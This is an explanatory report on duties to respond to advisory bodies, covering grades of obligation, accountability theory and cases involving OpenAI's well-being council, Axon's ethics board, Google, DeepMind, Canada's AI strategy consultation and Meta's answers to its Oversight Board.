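# Duties to respond to advisory bodies: how AI companies and governments can be made to answer recommendations

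## What a duty to respond is

A duty to respond is an obligation on a government, agency or company to answer recommendations from a body that cannot give orders, such as a parliamentary committee, an ombudsman, a commissioner, a scientific panel or an oversight board that a company has set up for itself. The recipient may reject a recommendation, but it still has to reply. Such duties are familiar in public law. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because AI companies and the governments that regulate them take advice from outside boards and panels.

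In this report, an advisory body is any board, panel, commission, inspector or citizens' assembly (a group of ordinary people who deliberate on a public question) that can recommend action but not order it. The addressee is the government, agency or company to which the body directs a recommendation. A recommendation is advice to do, or stop doing, something specific. If a panel reports only that a company's safety testing is inadequate, the company can dispute the finding but has no recommendation to accept or reject.

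### Five grades of obligation

Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its advisory board recommends delaying the release until the model passes a test in which outside examiners try to get it to help them break into a hospital's computers. What the company must do next depends on the rule it is under, and such rules come in five grades.

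| Grade | What the company must do | May it release on the planned day? |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to advise | Nothing | Yes |
| Voluntary promise to answer | Whatever it promised, for as long as it stands by the promise | Yes |
| Duty to respond | Answer by the deadline, in the form that the rule lays down | Yes, even if its answer is a refusal |
| Presumption to follow | Delay the release, unless it has a good reason not to | Only with such a reason |
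| Binding decision | Delay the release until the model passes | No |

A duty to respond does not by itself require the recipient to answer before it acts. If a company has two months to respond and plans to launch a model in three weeks, it can publish its refusal after the launch and still meet the deadline. A drafter who wants the response to come before the launch has to make that an explicit requirement.

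OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being works on an invitation to advise. A body invited on these terms may still get a reply. A witness for an advisory group to a Canadian government department said in testimony on openparliament.ca that "we are not expected to receive a response", but added that officials had briefed the group orally. The witness did not blame the department, and said that responding to every item would take officials a lot of time. That is a fair point, and it applies to every stronger grade. Still, the department chose how to reply, and it gave no specific written answer that anyone else could read.

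An addressee that voluntarily promises to respond sets its own terms and can drop them. Australian governments have promised to answer parliamentary committees within three months, and ministers who could not do so were to tell Parliament and give reasons (James 2017). In June 1996 the Howard government presented a paper to the House affirming the commitment. The reaffirmation points to a weakness of promises, since a new government or chief executive may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise.

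How much of that freedom a duty to respond removes depends on the drafting. Under Ireland's *Heritage Act, 1995*, the minister "shall respond" to a recommendation from the Heritage Council within six months. The section does not require reasons, so a one-line response would comply. The British *Duty to respond to Commissioner's recommendations*, which covers reports by the Commissioner for Victims and Witnesses, requires more. For each recommendation, the addressee must publish either the action it has taken or proposes to take, or an explanation of why it will take none. A response that declines a recommendation and gives reasons is a reasoned rejection.

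Comply or explain is similar to a duty to respond, but the addressee has to give reasons only if it does not follow the recommendation. A company that delays a release as recommended, for example, does not have to write a response. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the British financial system as a whole, can make recommendations on this basis to the two main financial regulators. In the statutory wording that Better Regulation reproduces, a regulator that departs from such a recommendation must tell the committee how far it has departed and why. The committee can also give those regulators binding directions, which are not advice, and make general recommendations to other bodies without the comply-or-explain condition. The grade of duty therefore depends on the rule behind each recommendation, and one body may have powers of several grades.

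Under a presumption to follow, a body needs more than disagreement to reject a recommendation. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, for example, requires a public body to take all reasonable steps to follow certain recommendations of the Future Generations Commissioner. The duty is weakened because the body itself judges whether it is "satisfied" that it has a good reason to depart, and because it may instead decide on "an alternative course of action". A company under the same wording could perhaps still launch on time by limiting the first release to a few hundred vetted customers, provided that it published its reasons and described the alternative.

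### Why an answer could matter when it may be no

A government or company that is free to refuse a recommendation can treat its reply as a formality. The judge Hersch Lauterpacht considered a version of this problem in a separate opinion at the International Court of Justice (1955). The case concerned the voting rules under which the United Nations General Assembly supervised the administration of South West Africa, now Namibia. Lauterpacht drew a comparison with trust territories, which individual states governed under United Nations supervision. Those states often refused the Assembly's recommendations. When the Assembly recommended considering universal suffrage in Western Samoa, the administering state replied that this would force a radical change on Samoan custom.

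Lauterpacht accepted that an administering state could refuse a recommendation, because it was directly responsible for the people of the territory, while the Assembly had a heavy workload, sometimes lacked expert advice, and could not always foresee how a measure would affect the territory's other laws. But he thought the state had to consider the recommendation in good faith and, if it decided against it, explain why. He called this obligation "rudimentary, elastic and imperfect", but still considered it a legal obligation.

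The opinion is one judge's, and the parallel with a company is inexact in two ways. Lauterpacht could point to trusteeship agreements in which nearly all the administering states had undertaken to collaborate with the Assembly. A company that has signed no such agreement and is not covered by a statute has no such duty to its advisory board. His case for leaving the final decision to the administering state also rested partly on its responsibility for governing the territory well. An AI company does not govern the people whom a bad release might harm, though it knows more than its board about its own model and finances, which is a reason to let it decide.

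A duty to respond forces somebody to decide what the company thinks of a recommendation. Without it, a recommendation to delay a launch can sit in an inbox until launch day, and the company will have rejected it without anyone choosing to. Some rules explicitly require the recipient to consider the recommendation. British authorities that receive recommendations in the Independent Monitoring Authority's *Reports following an inquiry* must "have regard to" them as well as reply.

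Whether people think better because they will have to answer is another matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, put 325 people through an experiment on four disputed policies, among them capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed that their views would stay confidential. Others expected to justify them to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after they committed themselves to a position, and the researchers scored how many sides of the question those thoughts took in and how well they connected them. The results supported three predictions:

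- People who knew the audience's views, and had no commitment to defend, shifted their own views towards them.
- People who did not know the audience's views, and had not yet committed themselves, thought in more complex and self-critical ways.
- People who had already committed themselves spent most of their effort on justifying the commitment.

These were individuals giving opinions, so applying the finding to executives with a product to ship is a guess. If it does apply, it is a problem for a duty to respond. A board that has just published a recommendation has made its views known, and a company that has announced a launch date has committed itself, so the company's answer is likely to defend what it had already decided. The duty is more likely to work if the company knows, while its plans are still open, that it will have to explain them to readers whose reactions it cannot predict.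 Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that the ones that do take careful design.

The other effects of a duty to respond are on outsiders. Without a deadline, nobody can say on what day a company failed to answer, but once a deadline has passed, a journalist can report that the company missed it. Scottish legislation on a commissioner's *Formal investigations* allows the commissioner to publicise a failure to respond.

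An answer also leaves a record that others can use. The Financial Policy Committee has to answer recommendations from the Treasury, and under the *Financial Services Act 2012* the Treasury must publish those answers and lay them before Parliament. Over time the record can show more than any single reply. In December 1950 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report what administering states had done about its resolutions and, where they had done nothing, what reasons they had given. Lauterpacht thought that a state which kept disregarding the Assembly might eventually be abusing its discretion rather than using it lawfully, and only a record of earlier refusals could show that. Acceptances need tracking too, since a company can accept a recommendation and then not act on it. The published state of an accepted recommendation, such as in progress or complete, is its implementation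 status.

A duty to respond could also encourage concealment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing freedom-of-information laws, observes that officials who know that others may be watching might behave better, but might also hide the awkward parts, for example by talking instead of writing. A company could likewise publish a tidy answer without keeping minutes of the discussion behind it.

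Finally, the duty exposes bad reasons to challenge. A company that gives no reason for launching on time has made no claim that anyone can disprove. If it writes that the test is unreliable, the people who designed the test can reply, and a later incident may show who was right. Where the addressee is a public authority, a court may also examine its reasons in judicial review, which covers whether the authority acted lawfully, not whether it chose the best policy. The Consultation Institute describes a 2015 Scottish case in which ministers approved a project against the recommendation of the official who examined it. The judges held that the ministers' published reasons were not intelligible enough to justify overturning the official's reasoning.

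A company's true reasons for rejecting a recommendation may be unsafe to publish. It might reject the hospital test, for example, because running it would expose a flaw that attackers could exploit. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* discusses a similar problem with the "Glomar response", in which an American agency refuses even to confirm that a document exists because the ground for withholding it would reveal its content. The entry finds such answers defensible if the public has been able to debate the permitted grounds for secrecy beforehand and there are procedural checks. A duty to respond could follow the same approach by listing a few grounds on which the company may keep its reasons confidential and requiring that someone outside the company still read them.

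### How much accountability a bare duty supplies

Supporters often say that these duties make companies accountable. That claim can be checked against the definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a scholar of public administration, found that people used "accountability" for almost anything good about government, and he narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the invented case, the company is the actor and the advisory board is the forum.

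A bare duty to respond only partly completes the informing step. The company must address its answer to a particular forum, unlike a press release. But Bovens asks for explanation and justification, and a company could meet a duty on the Irish model by answering just "no", so the drafter has to add a requirement to give reasons.

A duty to respond does not in itself provide for questioning. Once the company has replied, the exchange is over, unless the rule lets the board write back and obliges the company to answer again. The duty also includes no formal step for judging the reply. The board can publicly call the reply weak, as any newspaper can, but this is different from an adequacy review, in which someone other than the addressee judges whether an answer, or the action it promised, is good enough.

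Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information", but he counts bad publicity as a consequence. By that definition, a company faces a little accountability when it publishes its answer and almost none when it replies in a private letter.

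He also notes that many ombudsmen and auditors are effective even though they cannot enforce their recommendations. Most of them report to a minister or a parliament that can apply pressure, which he calls diagonal accountability. This seems the most useful idea in the article for AI, because a board that a company appoints and pays for may have no such body to apply pressure on its behalf. A bare duty to respond would probably be more useful to a panel that reports to a regulator, since the regulator could press the company to act.

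Bovens, however, applies accountability only to past conduct. In his scheme, advice on a release that has not yet happened is consultation, an input to the decision, and the company gives an account only when it explains what it did with the advice. He concedes that the distinction is less clear in practice, because actors who expect a bad verdict often adjust their plans beforehand. A duty to respond relies on this kind of adjustment.

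### Six design questions

Two rules that both oblige someone to respond can differ in nearly everything else. The differences come down to six questions.

1. Who may recommend, and about what? The comply-or-explain recommendations of the Financial Policy Committee may not concern a single named firm, a limit that would exclude the invented recommendation altogether.
2. Who must answer? Where the Commissioner for Victims and Witnesses addresses a government department, the minister in charge has to reply. For a company it could be the directors, the chief executive or a press officer, and the choice affects who has to read the recommendation.
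3. What must the answer say? A rule may require a bare reply, a yes or no, reasons, or a plan of action, and may require them for each recommendation or only for the report as a whole.
4. By when? Besides the length of the period, its starting point matters. The 56 days for answering the Commissioner for Victims and Witnesses run from publication of the report, whereas the Irish minister's six months run from receipt.
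5. Who judges the answer? It may be the addressee itself, the advisory body, a regulator, a court or nobody.
6. What follows a failure? An addressee can miss the deadline, answer badly, or accept a recommendation and then not carry it out, and a remedy for one of these may do nothing about the others. Much depends on whether there is a challenge route, a procedure for contesting a missing or inadequate answer in a court, a legislature, an arbitration or before the advisory body itself.

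## Advice that could be ignored: cases from AI

AI companies and governments have often received outside advice without any rule requiring them to answer it. Such advice can fail in four ways: it may stay unpublished, it may get no answer, the recipient may answer only the convenient parts, or the recipient may abolish the body that gave it, even if that body's work was otherwise going well.

### OpenAI's council: advice that stayed private

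OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025, with members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), they would "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI would still make the decisions: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and said it would share what came out of the work. It did not say when it would share this, or commit to answering the council's recommendations.

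Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI first planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

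In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, and according to the *Journal*, every member objected. They expected some users to become unhealthily dependent on an erotic chatbot and minors to get past the age checks. One member, thinking of people who killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it planned to go ahead.

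There was evidence to support the worry about minors. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, and roughly 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI told the *Journal* its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. OpenAI therefore responded publicly to one of the council's objections, but it did so in reply to a newspaper.

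In early March OpenAI postponed the launch. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, the company cited other priorities and said that "getting the experience right will take more time", but did not mention the council. The public had no way of knowing that the council's members had objected until the *Journal* reported it in mid-March, about two months after they did so. At that point OpenAI still aimed to launch in about a month, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*.

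On 26 March, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the erotic chat feature on hold indefinitely and told the *Financial Times* that it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments, according to an agency report in The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In early September, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

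OpenAI ended up roughly where its advisers had wanted it to be. Their advice had some effect, but it is hard to say how much because so many other things pushed the same way. Some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission. Investors saw a risk to its reputation and little money in return. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds that when engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.

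The timing suggests that the private advice had less effect than the press coverage. OpenAI kept working on adult mode for about two months after its council unanimously objected, then gave it up within about two weeks of a newspaper reporting the objection. But the research that OpenAI now wants concerns emotional attachment, the council's first worry, so the advice may have had some influence. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* attributes the delay to the advisers' resistance, though it reports no evidence that this resistance was decisive. A published reply from OpenAI to its council might have settled the question. If OpenAI had been bound by the 56-day limit that applies to answers to the British victims' commissioner, it would have had to answer a recommendation published in January by late March at the latest.

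The public cannot even keep track of who sits on the council. Engadget reported eight members in March 2026, but the version of OpenAI's announcement online that June lists six and does not explain the difference.

### Axon's ethics board: advice overtaken by an announcement

Axon, the American company that makes Taser electroshock weapons and police body cameras, had a more open arrangement. Its AI Ethics Board existed to "guide and advise the company" on the ethics of AI in policing, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, organised the board's meetings and research and published reports of its conclusions, the first in June 2019.

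Axon's arrangement with its AI ethics board worked tolerably well for some years. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the departing members credited the board with influencing Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. Axon had also rejected some of their advice, and they had joined knowing that they were "advisory only".

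In 2021 Axon told its advisory board about Project ION, a plan to mount Tasers on drones. The members discussed it for about a year, and in May 2022 they voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would have used the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The majority's main doubts were that police agencies often failed to enforce their own policies and differed widely in how responsibly they could handle new technology, and that Axon could not properly vet the people who would fly the drones. The Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways* records that the board took into account Axon's willingness to accept meaningful safeguards, and that the majority still voted no. Because Axon was free to overrule them, the members also drew up controls in case the company ran a pilot anyway.

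On 24 May a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to AI surveillance that would watch for shootings. Axon's ethics board had never considered such a use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public before consulting the board, "as our operating principles required". Axon's announcement, which UAS Vision reposted, did disclose the earlier disagreement by mentioning the majority's vote on police drones.

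Nine of the twelve members resigned. After one of them told Reuters about the planned resignations, Smith said on 5 June that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback", according to a Reuters report in Al Arabiya, *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The members published their statement the next day. They had only just begun a public report explaining why they opposed the pilot when Axon announced the project. Policing Project (2023) released that report in January 2023, eight months after the vote, as the work of former members.

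Axon's fault was breaking its promise to consult the board, and a duty to respond might not have helped. Axon could still have made its 2 June announcement before responding, unless the rule required it to respond before acting. It could also have responded in full to the recommendation on the police pilot without mentioning schools, because the recommendation did not concern them. To cover this case, a rule would have had to require Axon to return to the board when its plan changed.

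The resignations seem to have made Axon pause the Taser drone within days, which the vote had not done. The announcement had also alarmed people outside the company, but the pause came straight after news of the resignations. But in April 2023 Axon described armed robots as an early concept worth exploring, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A spokesman told The Markup that September that Axon was still studying the Taser drone and had none for sale.

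The members could resign only once, and the council that replaced their board was weaker. Axon introduced this Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022. An Axon executive vice president heads it, and it advises on a limited number of products a year. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports had also disappeared from Axon's website. In a shareholder proposal, the Jubitz Family Foundation complained that Smith had still not committed to heeding the new council.

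### Canada's consultation: advice that the government summarised

In the autumn of 2025, Canada's government appointed a task force of experts to recommend what to include in a new national AI strategy, on subjects from research and adoption to safety and public trust. It consulted the public at the same time. Early in 2026, it published the experts' papers and its own summary of what it had heard.

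In a February 2026 post called "An Illusion of Consensus", Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compared the government's summary with the experts' papers and argued that the government had softened their advice. If he is right, the government responded selectively, which is harder to spot than silence because a summary looks like a reply. The government chose the themes and wording, and it did not have to say which recommendations it accepted. Anyone who read only the summary could not have known that an inconvenient proposal had been left out. The British rule on the victims' commissioner requires a reply to each recommendation, so a similar rule would have required the government to disclose the omission.

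Geist could make his criticism only because the papers were public, and nobody can do the same for OpenAI's council. His is one reader's judgement, however, and any short account of that many papers will lose some of their sharper points. The summary was also separate from the strategy. The softening is evidence of how the government reported the advice, but it is little evidence of what the government did with that advice, because a government can describe advice blandly and still follow it.

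### Google and DeepMind: advisers who lost their posts

Google's 2019 AI council ended before it had given any advice. On 26 March, the company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who were to consider difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on their discussions. More than two thousand employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her public positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. On 4 April, Google ended the council, saying that it could not work as intended in the current environment.

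The public learned a good deal about the dispute over the council's membership but nothing about what the members thought of Google's products, so the episode cannot show whether Google would have listened to them. It does show how little protection the council had, because Google had chosen the members and could dismiss them all within two weeks. A duty to respond would not have helped, since nobody had made a recommendation. The council would have needed an agreed way to appoint and replace members, so that a dispute about one of them did not end the council.

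DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, treated its outside critics better for longer. In 2016 its health division, which worked with British hospitals, appointed a panel of independent reviewers to scrutinise its work and report every year. The hospitals' use of Streams, an app that alerted doctors to patients with signs of acute kidney injury, had raised public concern about how much patient data DeepMind received. The reviewers published reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second, they pressed the company to be clearer about its business model and warned about the power it might gain over the health service. Because patients and journalists could read the criticism whether or not DeepMind liked it, the panel was more like Meta's Oversight Board, which publishes its own recommendations, than like OpenAI's council.

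In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into a new division, Google Health. The panel ended with the change. The company said this was because it had designed the panel for a British organisation, and the same structure would probably not suit a global one.

That may well have been the true reason, and there is no good evidence that DeepMind wanted to punish its reviewers. But outsiders had been asking how close DeepMind's health work would come to Google, and the reviewers lost their mandate to examine such questions just as the work moved there. They had been able to publish their findings, but their positions were not secure. A contract that fixed their term of office, or bound whoever took over the service, could have kept the panel in place during the reorganisation.

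### The case for informal advice

Informal advice can come early, before a company has decided what to do. Before the well-being council formally existed, OpenAI was already consulting several of its future members about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress, and OpenAI says their comments shaped the tone of the messages. This is the company's own account, but it is easy to believe, because rewording an unfinished alert takes little work. A formal recommendation on the same subject would probably have come later, once there was a design to object to. By then the company would have had a decision to defend, and in Tetlock's experiment, people who had already committed themselves to a position spent their effort defending it.

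Advisers can also be blunter in private. A person would probably say the phrase about the suicide coach in a meeting but take it out of a report. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be nervous about the phrase. The Next Web counted at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. If every objection from the council had gone into a public document, the families' lawyers could have quoted it, and OpenAI's own lawyers might have advised against briefing the council on adult mode at all. This seems a more serious objection to compulsory answers than the time they take to write, because a company that sets up its own board can usually choose what to ask it, and a duty to respond gives it a reason to ask for less advice.

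Some subjects are also kept secret for ordinary reasons. Axon showed its board a weapon that it had not yet announced, and the members valued seeing products the company was considering as well as those it sold. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes another group of outside advisers, introduced in September 2026 to guide how the company reviews and communicates mathematical results from its AI. At the time, an internal model was resolving long-standing open problems. These advisers presumably have to see results before the public does.

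The company benefits publicly from advice that nobody else can inspect. OpenAI published the names and credentials of its council members when it introduced them. A parent who reads that list may reasonably suppose that these experts have approved what ChatGPT does with teenagers. Between January and mid-March, that parent would have had no way to learn that all of them opposed the company's next big change. An expert on such a council lends the company a reputation but has little control over how the company uses it, short of resigning or talking to a reporter.

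Ryan Calo, one of the members who left Axon's board, concluded that ethics boards need the backing of law. "Law is the place where society goes to decide what's forbidden", he told The Markup. That is a strong case for regulating Taser drones directly, but it does not settle what a company should do about advice on the many choices that no law covers.

Axon's board had a workable procedure. It talked in private for a year, with access to the company's plans, then voted and started to write a public report. A duty to respond could likewise apply only to recommendations that an advisory body formally adopts, leaving earlier conversations confidential. The body would have to decide when advice becomes formal, because the company could otherwise keep awkward advice informal.

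## What an answer must say: Meta and its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, publicly answers recommendations one by one from the Oversight Board, an outside body that began work in October 2020. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove content or leave it up, increasingly including material made with AI. Meta publishes a table of its answers and later reports on what it did, so outsiders can check how a company behaves after promising to respond.

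According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, all of the Board's case decisions, which rule on individual posts, are binding on Meta. The Board can also make non-binding recommendations to change Meta's general rules, either alongside a case decision or in a policy advisory opinion, which Meta requests on a broader question. In *Oversight Board recommendations*, its table of answers, Meta undertakes to consider these recommendations and respond publicly to each within 60 days. A charter and bylaws set out the arrangement, but no statute requires Meta to answer. The Board is funded through a trust that Meta finances.

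The 60-day promise does not settle what a response has to contain. Meta settled that itself, with a set of standard labels.

### Five categories and three statuses

Meta puts each answer into one of five categories:

- **Implementing Fully:** Meta agrees, and has carried out the recommendation or will do so in full.
- **Implementing in Part:** Meta agrees with the overall aim, and has done or will do work "related to the board's guidance".
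- **Assessing Feasibility:** Meta is studying whether it can adopt the recommendation and what would follow if it did.
- **Work Meta Already Does:** Meta considers that an existing practice already meets the recommendation.
- **No Further Action:** Meta will not adopt the recommendation, because it is not feasible or because Meta disagrees about how to reach the goal.

Meta also gives each recommendation a status. "In progress" means that more updates will follow. "No further updates" closes a recommendation that Meta has rejected or says it already meets. "Complete" means that Meta has finished full or partial implementation "in line with our response", so Meta judges completion against its own response rather than the Board's recommendation.

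Any of the five can convey a real answer. In April 2024 Meta agreed in full to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it, and it has since marked that change complete. But when a recommendation is accepted in full without a date, the work can be delayed. In June 2024 Meta agreed to add links to two American government lists of terrorists wherever its rules mention them, and in August 2026 this was still in progress. Meta explained in the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025 that it was combining several edits to the same policy to keep the text coherent, which is sensible but a poor reason to take two years to add links.

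Partial acceptance covers the widest range of conduct. The Board once asked Meta to look at how often its reviewers reverse certain kinds of decision and to adjust how fast it acts on similar posts. Meta built a system to track those reversals but declined to rely on them alone, because past figures would leave out decisions that depended on exceptions to the rules. The Board can see from this answer which part of its request Meta accepted, and why Meta declined the rest. In another case the Board asked Meta to add "murzyn", a Polish word for a Black person, to its list of slurs. Meta decided to treat the word as a proxy for a protected group instead, so that it would act against attacks using the word without listing it as a slur. There may be good linguistic grounds for that, but Meta recorded the recommendation as partially implemented and complete even though it did not add the word to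 the list.

The response category "Work Meta Already Does" lets the company reject a recommendation's criticism while appearing to agree with it. After the attack on the United States Capitol in January 2021, the Board asked for a comprehensive review of how Facebook might have contributed to the false story of a stolen election, including an open reflection on the company's design and policy choices. In its table, Meta shortens this to a review of Facebook's "potential role" and a report on the findings, and lists it as work already done. The Board graded the response "not comprehensive" and recorded that Meta had published nothing to demonstrate the work.

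A plain refusal can be useful if it gives reasons the Board can dispute. Meta had partly accepted a recommendation to build tools for correcting notices that named the wrong rule when telling users they had broken one. It later changed its answer to "No Further Action", saying that such mistakes were rare and that the tools would take resources from other priorities. The Board could dispute this more easily if Meta had said how rare the mistakes were.

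### Sixty answers, 24 of them undecided

The 7 August 2026 edition of the table has 60 answers dated since the start of 2025, grouped below by the category Meta gave them in that edition.

| Category | Answered in 2025 | Answered in 2026 | Total | Marked complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing Fully | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Implementing in Part | 6 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Assessing Feasibility | 21 | 3 | 24 | 0 |
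| Work Meta Already Does | 1 | 4 | 5 | n/a |
| No Further Action | 2 | 2 | 4 | n/a |
| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 | 8 |

Meta openly refused only four recommendations, but it had not decided on 24. Most of the undecided ones were old. Of the 23 recommendations that Meta had answered more than a year before the date of the table, 15 were still under assessment.

Ten of those date from 20 June 2025, when Meta answered 17 recommendations. Several concerned its decision of 7 January 2025 to rewrite its rules on hateful conduct. The Board asked Meta to find out how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and people in poorer regions, to reduce those harms, and to report on its progress every six months. In its later update, Meta said it had assessed the risks before making the changes, had "begun considering options" for parts of the recommendation, and would give more detail in the next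 report. By August 2026, two of the six-monthly reports would have been due, and the recommendation was still under assessment.

On the same day, Meta answered a recommendation to delete the word "transgenderism" from its hateful-conduct policy. It is hard to see what Meta needs to assess about the feasibility of deleting a word. In its update, Meta mentions the value of being clear about what it allows, even where the text includes "potentially offensive terminology", which reads like an argument for keeping the word. If that is Meta's view, it could have refused on day 60 and given that reason.

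Other assessments look genuine. The Board proposed letting users choose a trusted account that could report bullying on their behalf. Meta replied that this would be technically difficult, that people might abuse it, and that a report from the target is an important sign that a remark is bullying and not banter. A company might need a year to work through those problems. The oldest assessment in the table is harder to defend. It began in June 2021 and concerns whether human reviewers should give priority to appeals that invoke an exception such as satire.

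The 2026 column looks better, with only three of 24 recommendations left under assessment even though Meta had had less time to decide them. The labels alone don't show why. Meta may have started deciding sooner, or it may have started choosing "in part" where it would once have chosen "assessing", since partial acceptances rose from a sixth of the answers to nearly half.

The statuses need similar caution. The 5 June 2026 edition of Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* listed none of the recommendations answered since July 2025 as complete. Two months later the table listed seven of them as complete, but Meta had already reported at least one of these, on the laws of war, complete in March. Meta also reported in March that it had finished partly implementing a recommendation to treat AI generation as a sign that the person shown in a sexual image had not consented, yet in August the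 table still listed it as under assessment. A count of completions from the table would therefore partly reflect how often Meta updates it.

### Two answers on AI-generated content

On 8 May 2026 Meta answered seven recommendations on misinformation and AI-generated content. It rejected one, said it already followed another, put two under assessment and accepted three in part.

Meta rejected one recommendation, which was to create a separate Community Standard on AI-generated content. Community Standards are Meta's public rules for users, and its rules on manipulated media are part of the standard on misinformation. The Board wanted the new standard to explain how Meta preserves records of where content came from, how it labels AI-generated content, and when users must disclose such content themselves. It argued that this would help people trust what they see.

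Meta's category for refusals combines two grounds that the Board would have to answer differently. If Meta thinks the standard is not feasible, the Board can ask what prevents it and suggest something smaller. If Meta thinks a separate standard is the wrong way to build trust, the two disagree about policy. Disagreement seems the likelier ground, since Meta is well able to write a rule. To answer the Board's argument, Meta would have to explain why users can do without these details, or where else they will find them. Saying that it takes AI-generated content seriously would not be enough, because the Board had not denied that.

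One of the recommendations that Meta accepted in part concerned Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching to a file a record of how it was made and altered. The Board wanted Meta to use them at scale, to show them to users clearly and consistently whenever they are available, and not to leave this information in its internal systems.

Suppose Meta attaches credentials to every video and shows them to users, but leaves out photographs. That would be partial acceptance in the ordinary sense. Now suppose it stores credentials for every file but shows users none. It would have refused the main point of the recommendation, but the label "Implementing in Part" would still fit because it would have done work related to the Board's guidance. A reader of the table cannot tell these cases apart, because Meta keeps its explanations in separate responses. Meta would need one more sentence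 to say which part it accepted and which it refused.

Meta also partly accepted a recommendation to invest in stronger tools for detecting AI-generated audio, images and video, and by 7 August it had marked the recommendation complete. Investment in detection has no natural end, particularly while generators keep improving, so "complete" can mean only that Meta finished the work it had decided to do.

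### Who decides that a recommendation is complete

The Board has tried to deal with this by attaching a test to many of its recommendations, in a sentence beginning "The Board will consider this recommendation implemented when". Meta prints the tests in its half-yearly appendix, but leaves most of the recent ones out of the table. It does not rely on the tests when it judges whether a recommendation is complete.

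In one case the Board asked Meta to tell Instagram users when it puts a warning screen over their posts, and why. The test for implementation was Meta's confirmation that users were getting these notices in every supported language. Meta wrote that "we don't explicitly notify users when a warning screen is applied to their content", listed other ways it explains its policies, and closed the recommendation as partly implemented and complete.

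Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow how posts spread, and replaced it with the Meta Content Library. The Board asked Meta to admit former CrowdTangle users to the new tool within three weeks of their applying. To judge compliance, it wanted a list of those users and proof that at least 75% had been admitted on time. Meta built a new application portal and marked the recommendation complete, but refused to share the list on grounds of privacy. That is a fair reason to withhold names, but Meta could have reported the percentage without them, and its update did not include it.

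The Board's tests are not always the best measure of progress. It wanted Meta to move its ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" from the rules on bullying to the rules on sexual exploitation. Meta left the ban where it was, but rewrote the exploitation rules to cover AI-generated nudity and apps that undress people in photographs. Someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of them may care more about this new coverage than about where the photoshop ban appears. Meta may therefore have served the recommendation's purpose even though it failed the test. This is a reason to let a company propose an alternative to a recommendation, provided it says that it is doing so.

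The Oversight Board also keeps its own tracker, where it gives Meta two grades on each recommendation. The first rates Meta's response as comprehensive, somewhat comprehensive or not comprehensive. The second rates implementation, and distinguishes changes demonstrated by published information from changes that Meta reports but has not shown with published information. This is an adequacy review in this report's terms, although Meta faces no penalty for a bad grade.

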